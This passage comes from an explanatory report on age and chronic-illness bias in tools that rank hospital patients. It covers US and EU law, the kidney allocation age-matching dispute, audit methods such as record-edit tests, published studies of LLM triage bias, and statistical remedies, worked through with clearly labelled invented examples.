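Tennessee's Medicaid programme cut the hospital stays it would pay for to 14 days a year. Of the disabled patients who used hospital services, 27.4% needed more than that, compared with 7.8% of other patients. The US Supreme Court upheld the limit in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985) because it applied to everyone and still gave disabled people meaningful access to care. A hospital that gave priority to short stays might rely on that decision, but a patient who never reached the front of the list could argue that they had been denied meaningful access.

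Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the main civil rights provision for US health care, bans discrimination by age and disability as well as by race, colour, national origin and sex. HHS applied it to algorithms in a 2024 rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, which covers "patient care decision support tools" in § 92.210 (Federal Register, 2024). The term includes both software and paper flowcharts for triage, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains, so it would also include a points system.

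Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs that measure age, disability or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. The cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited used age, so a hospital would have to check it. But the hospital could list every input correctly and still miss the algorithm's fault, which lay in its label, the outcome it was trained to predict.

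A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the ruling covers only provisions on gender identity and that the rest of the rule remains in force. The court did not strike down section 92.210, but it is unclear how actively HHS enforces that section.

### The plan to match kidneys by age

US kidney policy is a rare case in which officials applied age discrimination law to a ranking rule. In 2003, the OPTN began reviewing a system that ranked people mainly by time waited. Under that system, some kidneys that could have lasted for decades went to people with only a few years to live. Younger people who received kidneys from older donors often outlived them and needed another transplant.

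The OPTN first considered ranking everyone by predicted years of life gained from a transplant, a method called LYFT (life years from transplant). By June 2010, the HHS civil rights office was asking whether LYFT might break age discrimination law, according to Marginal Revolution. The OPTN said it abandoned LYFT because of its complexity, since a patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next.

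The OPTN's kidney committee suggested age matching, which was meant to be simpler, in a February 2011 paper. It would have offered 80% of kidneys first to people within 15 years of the donor's age. A 45-year-old would have had priority for kidneys from donors aged 30 to 60, and an 80-year-old for kidneys from donors aged 65 and over. The committee would have matched the other 20% by how long the kidney was likely to work and how long the patient was likely to live. American Medical News (2011) reported that the committee expected the average recipient to gain 5.4 years over staying on dialysis, up from 4.9.

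In August 2011, the committee received advice that age matching would not comply with the Age Discrimination Act. Accounts differ on where the objection came from. Eidelson names the HHS civil rights office, while KFF Health News reported that the committee's chair, John Friedewald, attributed it to the Department of Justice. The OPTN's account mentions only "legal experts" and says the plan "may be perceived as age discrimination". The committee dropped age matching before it became a formal policy proposal, and no court ruled on it. In the *Kidney Transplantation Committee Update* of November 2011, Friedewald told the OPTN's board that matching by longevity alone would survive legal scrutiny.

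Under the replacement, the 20% of adults with the longest predicted survival get priority for the best 20% of kidneys. The prediction, called estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS), uses age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. The OPTN published this plan in September 2012, its board approved it in June 2013, and it took effect in December 2014.

Friedewald compared the schemes for the board in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013). The table shows the projected gain from one year's kidneys.

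| Scheme | Extra years of life | Share of transplants going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

Dropping age matching from the 2011 plan removed 6,843 of the projected years, or 45% of the gain. These totals probably overstate the benefit, because they seem to count all the years people live after a transplant, including those they would have lived on dialysis. In Friedewald's 2011 figures, the plan's gain in "extra years" was only 5,112.

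### Why was one use of age acceptable and the other not?

According to the committee, officials considered the 15-year band "arbitrary". A patient 16 years older than the donor is not very different medically from one who is 14 years older. The officials accepted age in the EPTS score because it stood in for things like heart disease, which the OPTN's database didn't record.

Eidelson finds this distinction hard to defend. The new scheme also has a cut-off, and some patients just outside the top fifth would be in it if they were a year younger. Both schemes use age to predict how long patients will live. Adding diabetes and dialysis to the formula improves the prediction, but it doesn't show that using age is justified.

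Friedewald's own figures support Eidelson's point. The top fifth included 96.7% of adults on the list aged 18 to 25, 43.8% of those aged 36 to 45 and 10.1% of those aged 46 to 55. It included none of the 45,747 people aged 56 and over, who made up 46% of the list. An 80-year-old had no chance of priority for the best kidneys, although no rule set an age limit.

A better argument for the new scheme is that it uses age much less. Age matching would have governed the allocation of four-fifths of kidneys, whereas longevity matching governs one-fifth, and waiting time still largely decides who gets the rest. This would count heavily in the scheme's favour under a proportionality test like Britain's.

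Eidelson also argues that the legal test misses part of what people find offensive. The test under the Act is whether using age serves the programme's aims well enough. Older people may accept that they have fewer years left and still take a rule that ranks them last to mean that they are worth less. When the US Environmental Protection Agency valued the lives of people over 70 at about two-fifths less in two analyses in 2002, protesters wore price tags that read "Seniors on Sale, 37% Off". Hiding age inside a medical score may cause less offence, but it also makes the choice harder for patients to see and dispute, as people waiting for livers in the UK discovered.

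*Fixing a Mismatch* (Giorgakis et al., 2025) renews the case for matching donors and recipients by age. Eurotransplant, which shares organs among several European countries, has offered kidneys from donors aged 65 and over to recipients of similar age since 1999.

### Does the EU AI Act cover an elective waiting list?

The EU's AI Act regulates the software as well as the decision. Its strictest requirements, such as risk management, checks for bias in the data and human oversight, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A points system in which experts set every weight by hand probably falls outside the Act, because the definition of AI excludes rules written entirely by people. A model fitted to past records is much more likely to count as AI.

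Two of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act are close to elective care. Point 5(d) covers emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Elective care is by definition not emergency care, so a model that ranks a waiting list for hip surgery falls outside this point.

It is less clear whether point 5(a) applies. It covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public services, including health care, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those services. Maureen is already on the list, so a model that ranks her doesn't decide whether she is eligible, although ranking her low enough on a list that never empties has much the same effect as refusing her treatment.

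The European Commission addressed a similar question in draft guidelines presented on 19 May 2026. It classes software that checks whether people are eligible for preventive screening as high-risk. Software that only identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk, but the Commission attaches a condition about using the results to prioritise. That condition suggests that ranking patients could bring a system within point 5(a), though the example concerns screening, not surgery. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, so the guidelines won't settle the matter even when they are final. The firm found no formal timetable for adopting the guidelines.

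If point 5(a) applies, a hospital can't avoid it by leaving the final decision to a surgeon. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change a system's classification. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile individuals. Scoring people from their health records almost certainly counts as profiling.

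A ranking tool can also be high-risk as a medical device, if EU law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs this assessment. A tool like C2-Ai's, which predicts complications and suggests a priority code, would probably be high-risk if an EU hospital bought it, but a program that sorted patients by weeks waited would not be.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet in December 2026. They were due to begin for Annex III systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For medical devices and other regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines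 on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

EU data protection law restricts the use of health records much more tightly than the use of dates of birth, so a hospital could check its scores by age more easily than by chronic illness. The amending regulation already helps anyone who wants to test a model, because it extends the legal basis for processing sensitive data such as health records to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

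## How can an audit detect the bias?

A hospital that suspects its ranking model of bias will probably check first whether the model predicts its label equally well for every group. The US care-management algorithm passed that check while underestimating Black patients' need, which the check doesn't measure. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, warns that no basic check will reveal label choice bias. To detect it, an auditor has to decide what the model ought to predict and measure that as well.

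The usual check does detect a different fault, in which a tool measures the right thing but less accurately for some groups. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and it is less accurate for Black patients. Comparing its readings with blood tests reveals the error. In their work with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer and colleagues found that choosing the wrong target was far more common than this fault.

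The playbook is mainly about race. Its examples of legally protected groups include disabled people but not older people, so a hospital that follows it has to add age to the comparisons.

### Listing the tools and what they predict

The audit begins with an inventory of every algorithm the hospital uses or is developing. The playbook counts any number that staff use to inform a decision as an algorithm, so a simple points system belongs on the list. Staff often don't think of a score this way, so the playbook suggests asking them open questions about how they make decisions and searching the records system for words such as "score", "index" and "risk". One senior person, the steward, keeps the list up to date with help from a committee that includes patients.

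For each tool, the hospital then writes down the ideal target (what the tool should predict) and the actual target (what it does predict). The people who use a tool may not know its actual target. In the playbook's example, a team leader says that the team's "risk engine" predicts risk, but the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts next year's cost. To find the ideal target, the auditor asks what decision the score informs.

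The table shows three of the playbook's examples. The Emergency Severity Index is the five-level scale that most US emergency departments use to decide who is seen first.

| Tool | Ideal target | Actual target | Source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-appointment model | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more obstacles to attending |
| X-ray grade for knee arthritis | Severity of the arthritis | Severity a radiologist can see | Radiologists miss some causes of pain in underserved groups |
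| Emergency Severity Index | A condition needing immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient is likely to use | Equally ill patients use different amounts, depending on race and insurance |

An auditor can write down a ranking score's targets without any patient data. The UK liver score's two targets are years of life gained and years of life gained within five years. Writing them down would have been enough to prompt the objection that a patient group raised in 2015.

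### Comparing need at the same score

The main test is whether patients with the same score $S$ have the same average need $N$. For age, the gap at a score of $s$ is

$$\Delta_{\text{age}}(s) = E[N \mid S=s,\ \text{over 75}] - E[N \mid S=s,\ \text{under 65}],$$

and for chronic illness it is

$$\Delta_{\text{ill}}(s) = E[N \mid S=s,\ \text{two or more illnesses}] - E[N \mid S=s,\ \text{one or none}].$$

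Both should be zero at every score. A positive $\Delta_{\text{age}}$ means a bias against older patients. A hospital that ranks by capacity to benefit would replace need with capacity to benefit in the formula.

Obermeyer and colleagues recommend drawing this as a graph. The auditor sorts patients into bands by score and plots the average need in each band, with a separate line for each group. The bands should be narrow, because if the over-75s in a wide band mostly have scores near the top of the band, they will have greater need than the under-65s even if the score is fair.

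Checking whether each age group gets an equal share of the early places is a poor test for bias. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows why, using diabetes screening in the United States as an example. It assumes that screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk of diabetes exceeds 1.5%, which is true of 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. To screen the same share of both groups, doctors would have to turn away Asian patients with a risk of 2% and screen White patients with a risk of 1.2%, which would leave both groups worse off.

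Requiring equal error rates causes the same problem. With the 1.5% threshold, doctors would fail to screen 1.7% of the White patients who have diabetes and under 0.1% of the Asian patients who have it, simply because more of the White patients have low predicted risks. If older people on a hip surgery waiting list have worse hips on average, they should get more than an equal share of the early places.

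In an emergency department, missing a critically ill patient is worse than assessing someone unnecessarily, because the assessment is quick. The playbook therefore advises auditors there to focus on how often a tool misses critically ill patients. On an elective list, operating on one patient earlier delays another, so ranking a patient too high also does harm.

### An invented audit of a hip list

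Suppose Maureen's hospital audits the cost model that put her 10th. Everyone who joins the hip list fills in a questionnaire about pain and everyday tasks, like the Oxford Hip Score that surgeons already use. The hospital converts the answers to a scale from 0 (no problems) to 100 (the worst pain and disability). A year later, it compares the answers and the actual costs with the model's predictions. The figures are invented.

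| Predicted cost | Actual cost, under 65 | Actual cost, over 75 | Need, under 65 | Need, over 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000–3,000 | £2,510 | £2,480 | 38 | 50 |
| £3,000–4,000 | £3,470 | £3,520 | 44 | 57 |
| £4,000–5,000 | £4,490 | £4,460 | 50 | 65 |

The model passes the usual check on costs, which differ between the two age groups by less than 2% in every band. It fails the test on need because over-75s in the lowest band are as disabled by their hips as under-65s in the highest, yet the model ranks the older patients lower.

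The result for chronic illness is the opposite. Among patients with a predicted cost of £3,000–4,000, those with two or more chronic illnesses have an average need of 45, compared with 54 for those with one or none. Patients with several illnesses rank higher than their hip problems justify because their other illnesses raise their predicted cost.

The two errors may roughly cancel out for Maureen, who is over 75 and has two chronic illnesses, but they would not for an otherwise healthy 80-year-old with a badly damaged hip. The hospital should therefore also compare patients by age and illness together.

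Whether the result for chronic illness is a fault depends on what the hospital ideally wants to rank patients by. A hospital that wants to treat the worst hips first should correct it. A hospital that also wants to consider patients' general health would need a broader measure than a hip questionnaire, and the gap might shrink or disappear under that measure.

### Which measures of need don't depend on past care?

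A count of diagnoses is the easiest measure to get from hospital records, but it misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. Suppose that, at a certain score, the over-75s have four chronic illnesses each and the under-65s have three. If doctors have diagnosed all of the younger group's illnesses but only three-quarters of the older group's, both groups would appear to have three, and the audit would find no bias.

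This can happen because someone who can't get to a clinic has both a smaller bill and fewer recorded diagnoses. The Milliman test, which counted conditions from insurance claims, had this weakness. A count of diagnoses could also err in the other direction and exaggerate older people's need compared with younger people's, because older people usually see doctors more often and doctors may therefore have found more of their illnesses.

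Laboratory values, which the 2019 audit of the US care-management algorithm also used, are better because they measure how severe an illness is, whatever treatment the patient has had. But as Obermeyer and colleagues point out, hospitals have these results only for patients who came in and had the test. Laboratory values are also of little use for assessing a worn hip.

Patients' own reports suit a hip list better, provided everyone completes the questionnaire when they join the list. The answers can still mislead. An 85-year-old may think of pain as a normal part of ageing and report less of it than a 55-year-old whose hip is just as bad. If Maureen finds stairs difficult partly because heart failure makes her breathless, her answers would make her hip seem worse than it is.

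A functional test, such as timing how long a patient takes to stand up from a chair and walk a few metres, avoids differences in how people describe pain, but not the problem with Maureen's heart. Each measure has its own weaknesses, so the playbook recommends repeating the comparison with several. If older patients have worse pain scores, slower walking times and more severe arthritis than younger patients with the same ranking score, a fault in any one measure is unlikely to explain the gap.

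When no single measure is adequate, clinicians can help define what the audit should measure. For an audit of emergency triage at a large academic hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues asked doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss. The team then worked out how to identify those conditions from diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the hospital's records. They found that the existing triage scale identified critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients.

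### Small groups and missing patients

The gap of 15 points in the top band of the invented audit might be due to chance if few patients were in it. Suppose that there were 100 under-65s and 60 over-75s, and that need had a standard deviation of 20 points in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

$$15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{100} + \frac{20^2}{60}} \approx 15 \pm 6.4,$$

or roughly 9 to 21 points. The gap is probably real. But if the hospital looked only at people over 85 with heart failure and had five of them, the same gap would have an interval from about −3 to 33.

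Detecting a smaller bias requires far more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, the hospital would need about 250 patients in each group at a similar score. Few hospitals have that many very old people with several illnesses on one surgical list, so most would have to pool their data with other hospitals or combine the score bands in one statistical model. If an audit of a small group finds no significant difference, that is weak evidence that the tool is fair.

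Patients who don't return the questionnaire cause a different problem, because they may be the most ill. Suppose that 70% of the over-75s in the top band return it, with an average need of 65, and write $m$ for the average among the rest. The true average for the whole group is

$$0.7 \times 65 + 0.3m.$$

If the missing patients average 80, the group's true need is 69.5, and the audit has understated the gap. The gap would disappear only if the missing patients averaged 15, meaning they had almost nothing wrong with their hips. Auditors can use this kind of calculation to check whether missing answers could change the conclusion.

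An audit of the waiting list cannot cover people whose GPs never referred them. It could therefore show that the model treats everyone on the list fairly even if the decisions about who joins it are biased.

Missing outcomes are a bigger problem when the target is capacity to benefit. The hospital can give patients the questionnaire again a year after surgery to measure how much they have improved. It can't do this for patients the surgeon declined to operate on, who are often the oldest and frailest. The few frail patients who did have surgery were probably healthier than those who didn't, so their results are a poor guide to how the others would have done.

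### Changing one detail in the record

Auditors can run a different kind of test, called a record-edit test, without any data on need. They change one detail in a patient's record, run the model again and see whether the patient's place on the waiting list changes.

For a simple cost model, this test shows only what anyone could read from the weights. Changing Maureen's age from 79 to 60 lowers her score by £380, because the model adds £20 for each year of age. The test also does not detect label choice bias. Deleting her heart failure lowers her score by £1,400, which makes the model appear to favour people with heart failure. But if doctors undertreated such people in the past, the right figure might be £2,000.

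An auditor can edit a detail in a patient's record, such as age, and check whether the algorithm's output changes. These tests are more useful for large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, because nobody can see directly how much weight the models give to a patient's age. Most of these tests concern emergency triage rather than elective lists.

Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas improved on the basic test by using real patients' outcomes (*Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, UT Southwestern, 2026). They took records from emergency departments at two US academic hospitals and paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival. They then asked three open-source models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. When given neutral clinical information, all three models did much better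 than chance.

The researchers then added details such as mental health, drug use, age and earlier visits. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). Only one patient in each pair had later deteriorated, so the researchers could tell whether a detail had moved priority away from the patient who turned out to need it.

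Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harm in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and did some harm with every model at both hospitals. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused harm in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising descriptions, such as "17 visits in the past 12 months", were always more harmful than their neutral counterparts, such as "established patient with multiple chronic conditions", by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance did not cause consistent harm.

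The result for frequent visitors could matter to people with chronic illness, whose illness often takes them to hospital. The invented cost model treats frequent visits the opposite way, adding £300 to Maureen's score for each visit to A&E. UT Southwestern gives no separate result for age. The models compared two patients at a time instead of ranking a full waiting room, and no hospital was using them to make real decisions.

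### Tests that change the patient's age

In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 to choose between two invented patients 30,618 times, in seven situations such as allocating an earlier appointment at a specialist clinic. The patients were 30, 60 or 90 years old and also differed in characteristics such as race, sex and occupation. The instructions stated that both had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit.

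The odds that the model would choose a 90-year-old were 77% lower than for an otherwise identical 60-year-old. It treated 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds about equally. Being 90 reduced a patient's probability of selection from 50% to about 41%. The drop in probability is smaller than the drop in odds because the model strongly favored whichever patient came first in the prompt, often choosing that patient regardless of age.

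Gandhi and Balas told the model that the patients had the same prognosis and would benefit equally, which ruled out the medical reasons for preferring the younger one. But the model had to choose one patient, so even a slight preference could decide the result. They think this probably exaggerated the effects. They tested one model on one day in October 2025 and did not vary chronic illness.

Other tests show how age can interact with another characteristic. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), researchers switched the sex of emergency patients and left the rest of the record unchanged. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the female version was rated the less urgent of the two 0.91 times as often as the male version among patients aged 18 to 44, but 2.13 times as often among those aged 65 and over. An average across all ages would have hidden how much worse the older women did. Two of the other models showed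 no meaningful trend with age. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, also tested emergency triage for bias by sex and race, but not by age.

### Running a record-edit test well

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of the method. The researchers added one phrase at a time to 352 children's emergency records and asked ten models to rate urgency on the Emergency Severity Index. They didn't vary age, but auditors could use the same precautions for a waiting list.

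The team first ran each model five times on unchanged records. They excluded one model that gave the same answer all five times for only 3.7% of patients, because its answers would have changed no matter what they added to the records. They also tested facts that should raise urgency. When they added that the child was having a seizure, a model they had trained for triage raised the urgency every time, so its steady answers in the other tests didn't come from ignoring everything they added.

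Aljohani and colleagues counted increases and decreases in urgency separately. With the untrained version of the same model, mentioning stable housing changed the urgency rating for 18.8% of patients, nearly always lowering it. Mentioning homelessness changed the rating for a similar share, 18.2%, but mostly raised it.

Their results also show why auditors should compare two edits with each other as well as with the original record. Adding that a child had made several recent emergency visits lowered the untrained model's rating in 19.3% of cases, and adding that the child had made none lowered it in 19.6%. The rating seems to have fallen because a sentence was added, whatever its content. Testing only the first edit would have suggested a bias against frequent visitors. An auditor testing for bias against heart failure should therefore add "has heart failure" to one copy of the record and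 "does not have heart failure" to another.

### How often do developers report results by age or illness?

*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that few studies of AI triage give results by age. Even fewer give error rates or calibration for separate groups, and almost none look at combinations such as age and ethnicity. The paper cites a review of 22 studies, none of which tested AI triage on real patients' data in general practice. It also notes that older people are often underrepresented in the data that developers use to build these tools.

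The evidence from emergency departments has similar gaps. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and found that many reported calibration poorly or not at all. The findings on equity were projected from assumptions, not from observed outcomes for different groups. The review recommends checking calibration by group before hospitals use the tools routinely.

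These reviews cover triage. There seems to be no equivalent count for tools that rank elective lists, but the published results for C2-Ai's tool have the same gap.

Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that developers set limits in advance, such as a difference of no more than 5% between groups in the share of urgent cases that a tool catches, and review the model whenever it exceeds a limit. Such a limit would need a minimum group size, because if only 20 patients over 85 turned out to be urgent cases, missing one more would change the share caught by five percentage points.

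## What corrects the bias, and at what price?

A hospital whose audit finds a bias like the one on Maureen's list could retrain the model on a better label, remove some of the inputs, correct the predictions for the gap between cost and need, or give up prediction and rank patients by a points system.

### Changing the label

The most direct remedy is to predict something closer to need, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced cost with chronic conditions. On a hip list, the obvious choice is function, meaning how well patients can walk, climb stairs and look after themselves. If everyone fills in a questionnaire on joining the list, the hospital can rank people by their answers instead of predicting their present need. A model would then be useful only for predicting what the questionnaire can't show, such as how much worse a patient will be in six months.

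Collecting patients' answers to a questionnaire takes staff time, and patients who know the answers affect their place on the list have a reason to exaggerate. The questionnaire can also be biased. Health New Zealand's *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024) describes one that asks people waiting for cataract surgery how their sight affects their lives. Māori and Pacific patients had worse vision and more advanced cataracts than European patients, yet Māori patients' answers did not differ significantly from other people's. If 85-year-olds play down their pain in the same way, ranking by questionnaire would put them too low.

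### Why is benefit so hard to predict?

A hospital that wants to rank patients by capacity to benefit has a harder problem, because benefit is a causal quantity. Write $H(1)$ for a patient's health a year from now with the operation and $H(0)$ for their health at the same date without it. The benefit is

$$B = H(1) - H(0),$$

and the records only ever contain one of the two terms.

Analysts might try to get round this by comparing patients who had surgery with similar patients who didn't. The difference between the two groups' average health is

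$$E[B \mid \text{surgery}] + \big(E[H(0) \mid \text{surgery}] - E[H(0) \mid \text{no surgery}]\big).$$

The first term is the average benefit to the people who had surgery. The part in brackets is how much the groups would have differed if nobody had had surgery.

In an invented example, surgeons operate on the fitter patients among a group of frail 85-year-olds with bad hips. A year later, on a scale of function from 0 to 100, with 100 the best, those who had surgery average 70 and those who didn't average 30. The patients who had surgery would have averaged 45 without it, so their true benefit was 25 points, not the 40-point difference between the groups. A model trained on these records would overestimate the benefit of surgery for frail patients. If surgeons had instead chosen the patients with the worst hips, the model would underestimate it.

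A randomised trial would solve this, but few surgeons would agree to randomise a patient who they think needs an operation. Comparing hospitals is easier. Suppose one hospital operates on 75% of the frail patients referred to it and another on 61%, and the first hospital's referred patients average 2.8 points more function a year later. If the patients and the rest of their care are alike, the extra operations account for the difference, and each added about $2.8 / 0.14 = 20$ points. This estimate applies to the patients on whom surgeons disagree, and it depends on the assumption that the hospitals are otherwise alike, which the data can't fully confirm.

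How well patients function before surgery may be a usable substitute. In a New Zealand study that Health New Zealand cites, patients' improvement was strongly related to how impaired they were beforehand but only weakly related to surgeons' priority scores. Some of the link with impairment is probably a statistical artefact, since people who fill in a questionnaire on an unusually bad day tend to score better the next time, whether or not they have surgery.

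Even a perfect prediction of benefit would not necessarily help older people. Early critics of New Zealand's scoring system warned that maximising benefit could disadvantage older people or those with comorbidities, and argued for ranking patients by urgency of need instead.

### Can a model do better with less information?

A hospital with no better label than cost may still be able to improve the ranking by removing inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* proves that extra inputs can make a model worse when its label is a proxy. Analysts usually include every input they have because they assume that more information can only help.

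The paper's main example is a model that predicts arrests instead of crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests and only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. But they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime.

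Write $N$ for need, $Y$ for the label, $Z$ for the input in doubt and $X$ for all the other inputs. When the prediction is linear in $Z$, the paper shows that leaving $Z$ out does not increase the mean squared error for need, and normally reduces it, if

$$\text{sign}\,\text{Cov}(N, Z \mid X) = -\,\text{sign}\,\text{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X).$$

In words, among patients who look the same on every other input, $Z$ goes with more need but a lower label, or the reverse.

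Age could meet this condition. In the invented example from the discussion of cost, the 50-year-old had a need of 5 and care that cost £5,000, while the 82-year-old had a need of 6 and care that cost £4,200. If patients like these were equally common and had identical records apart from their age, a model without age would have to predict the average cost for both.

| | 50-year-old | 82-year-old |
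|---|---|---|
| Need, valued at £1,000 a point | £5,000 | £6,000 |
| Prediction with age as an input | £5,000 | £4,200 |
| Prediction without age | £4,600 | £4,600 |

When the model uses age, its estimate is exactly right for the younger patient and £1,800 too low for the older one. Removing age changes the errors to £400 and £1,400 respectively and reduces the mean squared error by about a third. The 82-year-old, who should rank first, then ties with the younger patient instead of ranking below them.

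Now suppose that the 82-year-old's need is 8, so their care costs £5,600. Older age now goes with both greater need and higher cost, so including age correctly puts the older patient first, and removing it makes the errors larger. In this example, the hospital should remove age if the 82-year-old's need is between 5 and about 7.1, and keep it if their need is higher. The hospital can't tell which case applies from its accounts, because they don't record need. It must have measurements of need for at least a small sample of patients.

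### The test on the care-management data

The paper also tests the idea on the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released from their audit. To protect patients' privacy, they released artificial records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. One model predicted the next year's costs from 150 inputs, covering age, sex, race, current health and past spending. A second model used only the 128 inputs on current health.

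Each model then selected patients for the programme and was judged by how many of them had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients. In this test, there was no trade-off between equity and accuracy in finding sick people. The smaller model would be less accurate only at predicting cost.

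The result is encouraging for anyone who has to use a cost label, but it provides little evidence about age. The smaller model left out past spending, race, sex and age all at once, and omitting past spending may well account for most of the improvement. Rode and Leida gave the absence of past spending as one reason their own cost models showed no racial gap. The outcome measure may also favour the smaller model, since current diagnoses naturally help predict how many diagnoses a patient will have next year.

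### Why age should often stay in

The usual advice to add information holds when the label differs from need only by random error unrelated to the inputs. The same paper proves that, in this case, adding information doesn't make the predictions of need worse and generally improves them.

Removing age from a good model can hurt older people. Suppose a six-month delay raises the risk of a serious complication by two percentage points for 50-year-olds and six for 80-year-olds with the same recorded illnesses. If the two groups are the same size, a model without age would predict an increase of four points for both. The 80-year-olds would lose the priority that their higher risk justifies.

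Deleting age may not remove its influence anyway, because other inputs reveal it. A patient with cataracts, a prescription for osteoporosis and a nursing-home address is unlikely to be 40. In a weighted sum fitted by least squares, the effect is easy to calculate. If $b_{\text{age}}$ is the weight that age had and $d_j$ is how many years older patients are, on average, when input $j$ is present and the other inputs are the same, then removing age changes the weight on input $j$ to

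$$b_j + b_{\text{age}}\, d_j.$$

Removing age from a model can move part of the bias from older people to people with chronic illness. Suppose a hospital spends less on older people, so the weight on age is −£30 per year of age, and patients with heart failure are ten years older than otherwise similar patients. If the weight on heart failure is £1,400 with age in the model, it falls to £1,100 without it. A 55-year-old with heart failure then loses £300 from their score because the hospital underspends on older people.

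Analysts can prevent this by fitting the model with age included and then scoring everyone as if they were the same age, say 60. Heart failure keeps its own weight of £1,400, and nobody gains or loses points for being old. But this is right only if age should not count. It also looks odd to patients, who will see that the hospital asked their age and then scored them as if they were 60.

### Estimating the gap between label and need

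*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proposes keeping the awkward input and using it to correct the label. The method is a measurement model, a set of equations for how the recorded label came to differ from the truth.

Their example is diabetes in the United States. A doctor deciding whom to test could train a model on past diagnoses, but many people with diabetes have never been diagnosed. Earlier research estimated that about 16% of people with diabetes who have health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 29% of those who don't. A model trained on diagnoses will therefore underestimate everyone's risk, especially that of uninsured people.

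A rough correction is to divide the predicted chance of a diagnosis by the share of cases that doctors find. If an insured and an uninsured patient both have a 10% chance of a diagnosis, their chances of having diabetes are about

$$\frac{10\%}{0.84} = 11.9\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10\%}{0.71} = 14.1\%.$$

Mikhaeil and colleagues do this with a more refined model, in which each person has a hidden severity of disease and a doctor diagnoses it only once severity passes a threshold. The threshold is higher for uninsured people, and they set both thresholds so that the model reproduces the 16% and 29%.

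They tested it on a national health survey that measured people's blood sugar, which revealed the diabetes that doctors had missed. The corrected model classified 86.2% of people correctly, a small gain over the 85.8% for an ordinary model trained on diagnoses. Its risk estimates were clearly better, with a mean squared error of 0.010 instead of 0.014, about as good as the 0.011 of a model trained on who really had diabetes. Leaving out insurance status, the remedy from the kitchen-sink paper, made almost no difference to these overall figures.

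The method works here because someone had already measured how many cases doctors miss, which can't be worked out from diagnoses alone. In a simulated example about crime, Mikhaeil and colleagues show that a wrong assumption about how many cases are missed makes the predictions less accurate and can bring the bias back.

To correct a cost label for age, a hospital would need to know how much less the health service spends on older people for the same need, and nobody has a good figure. The 82-year-old's care costs £4,200. If the health service spends £700 per point of need on older patients, their need is 6 and they should come before the 50-year-old, whose need is 5. At £900 per point, their need is 4.7 and they should come second. The order changes at £840. Analysts can at least run the model with several plausible rates and check whether the ranking changes, which an ordinary cost model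 doesn't allow.

The correction also has to treat people differently according to their group, which Mikhaeil and colleagues warn may be unlawful in the United States when the group is protected. In Britain, a hospital could try to justify an adjustment for age as proportionate, but it would need better evidence for the size of the adjustment than now exists.

### Points instead of predictions

New Zealand was one of the first countries to rank patients for planned surgery by explicit points. In the 1990s a government committee introduced the Clinical Priority Assessment Criteria (CPAC), a set of scoring forms. A specialist rates the patient on clinical, personal and social factors, and each rating adds points to a total. Hospitals use the total to decide how soon to treat the patient, or whether to put them on the list.

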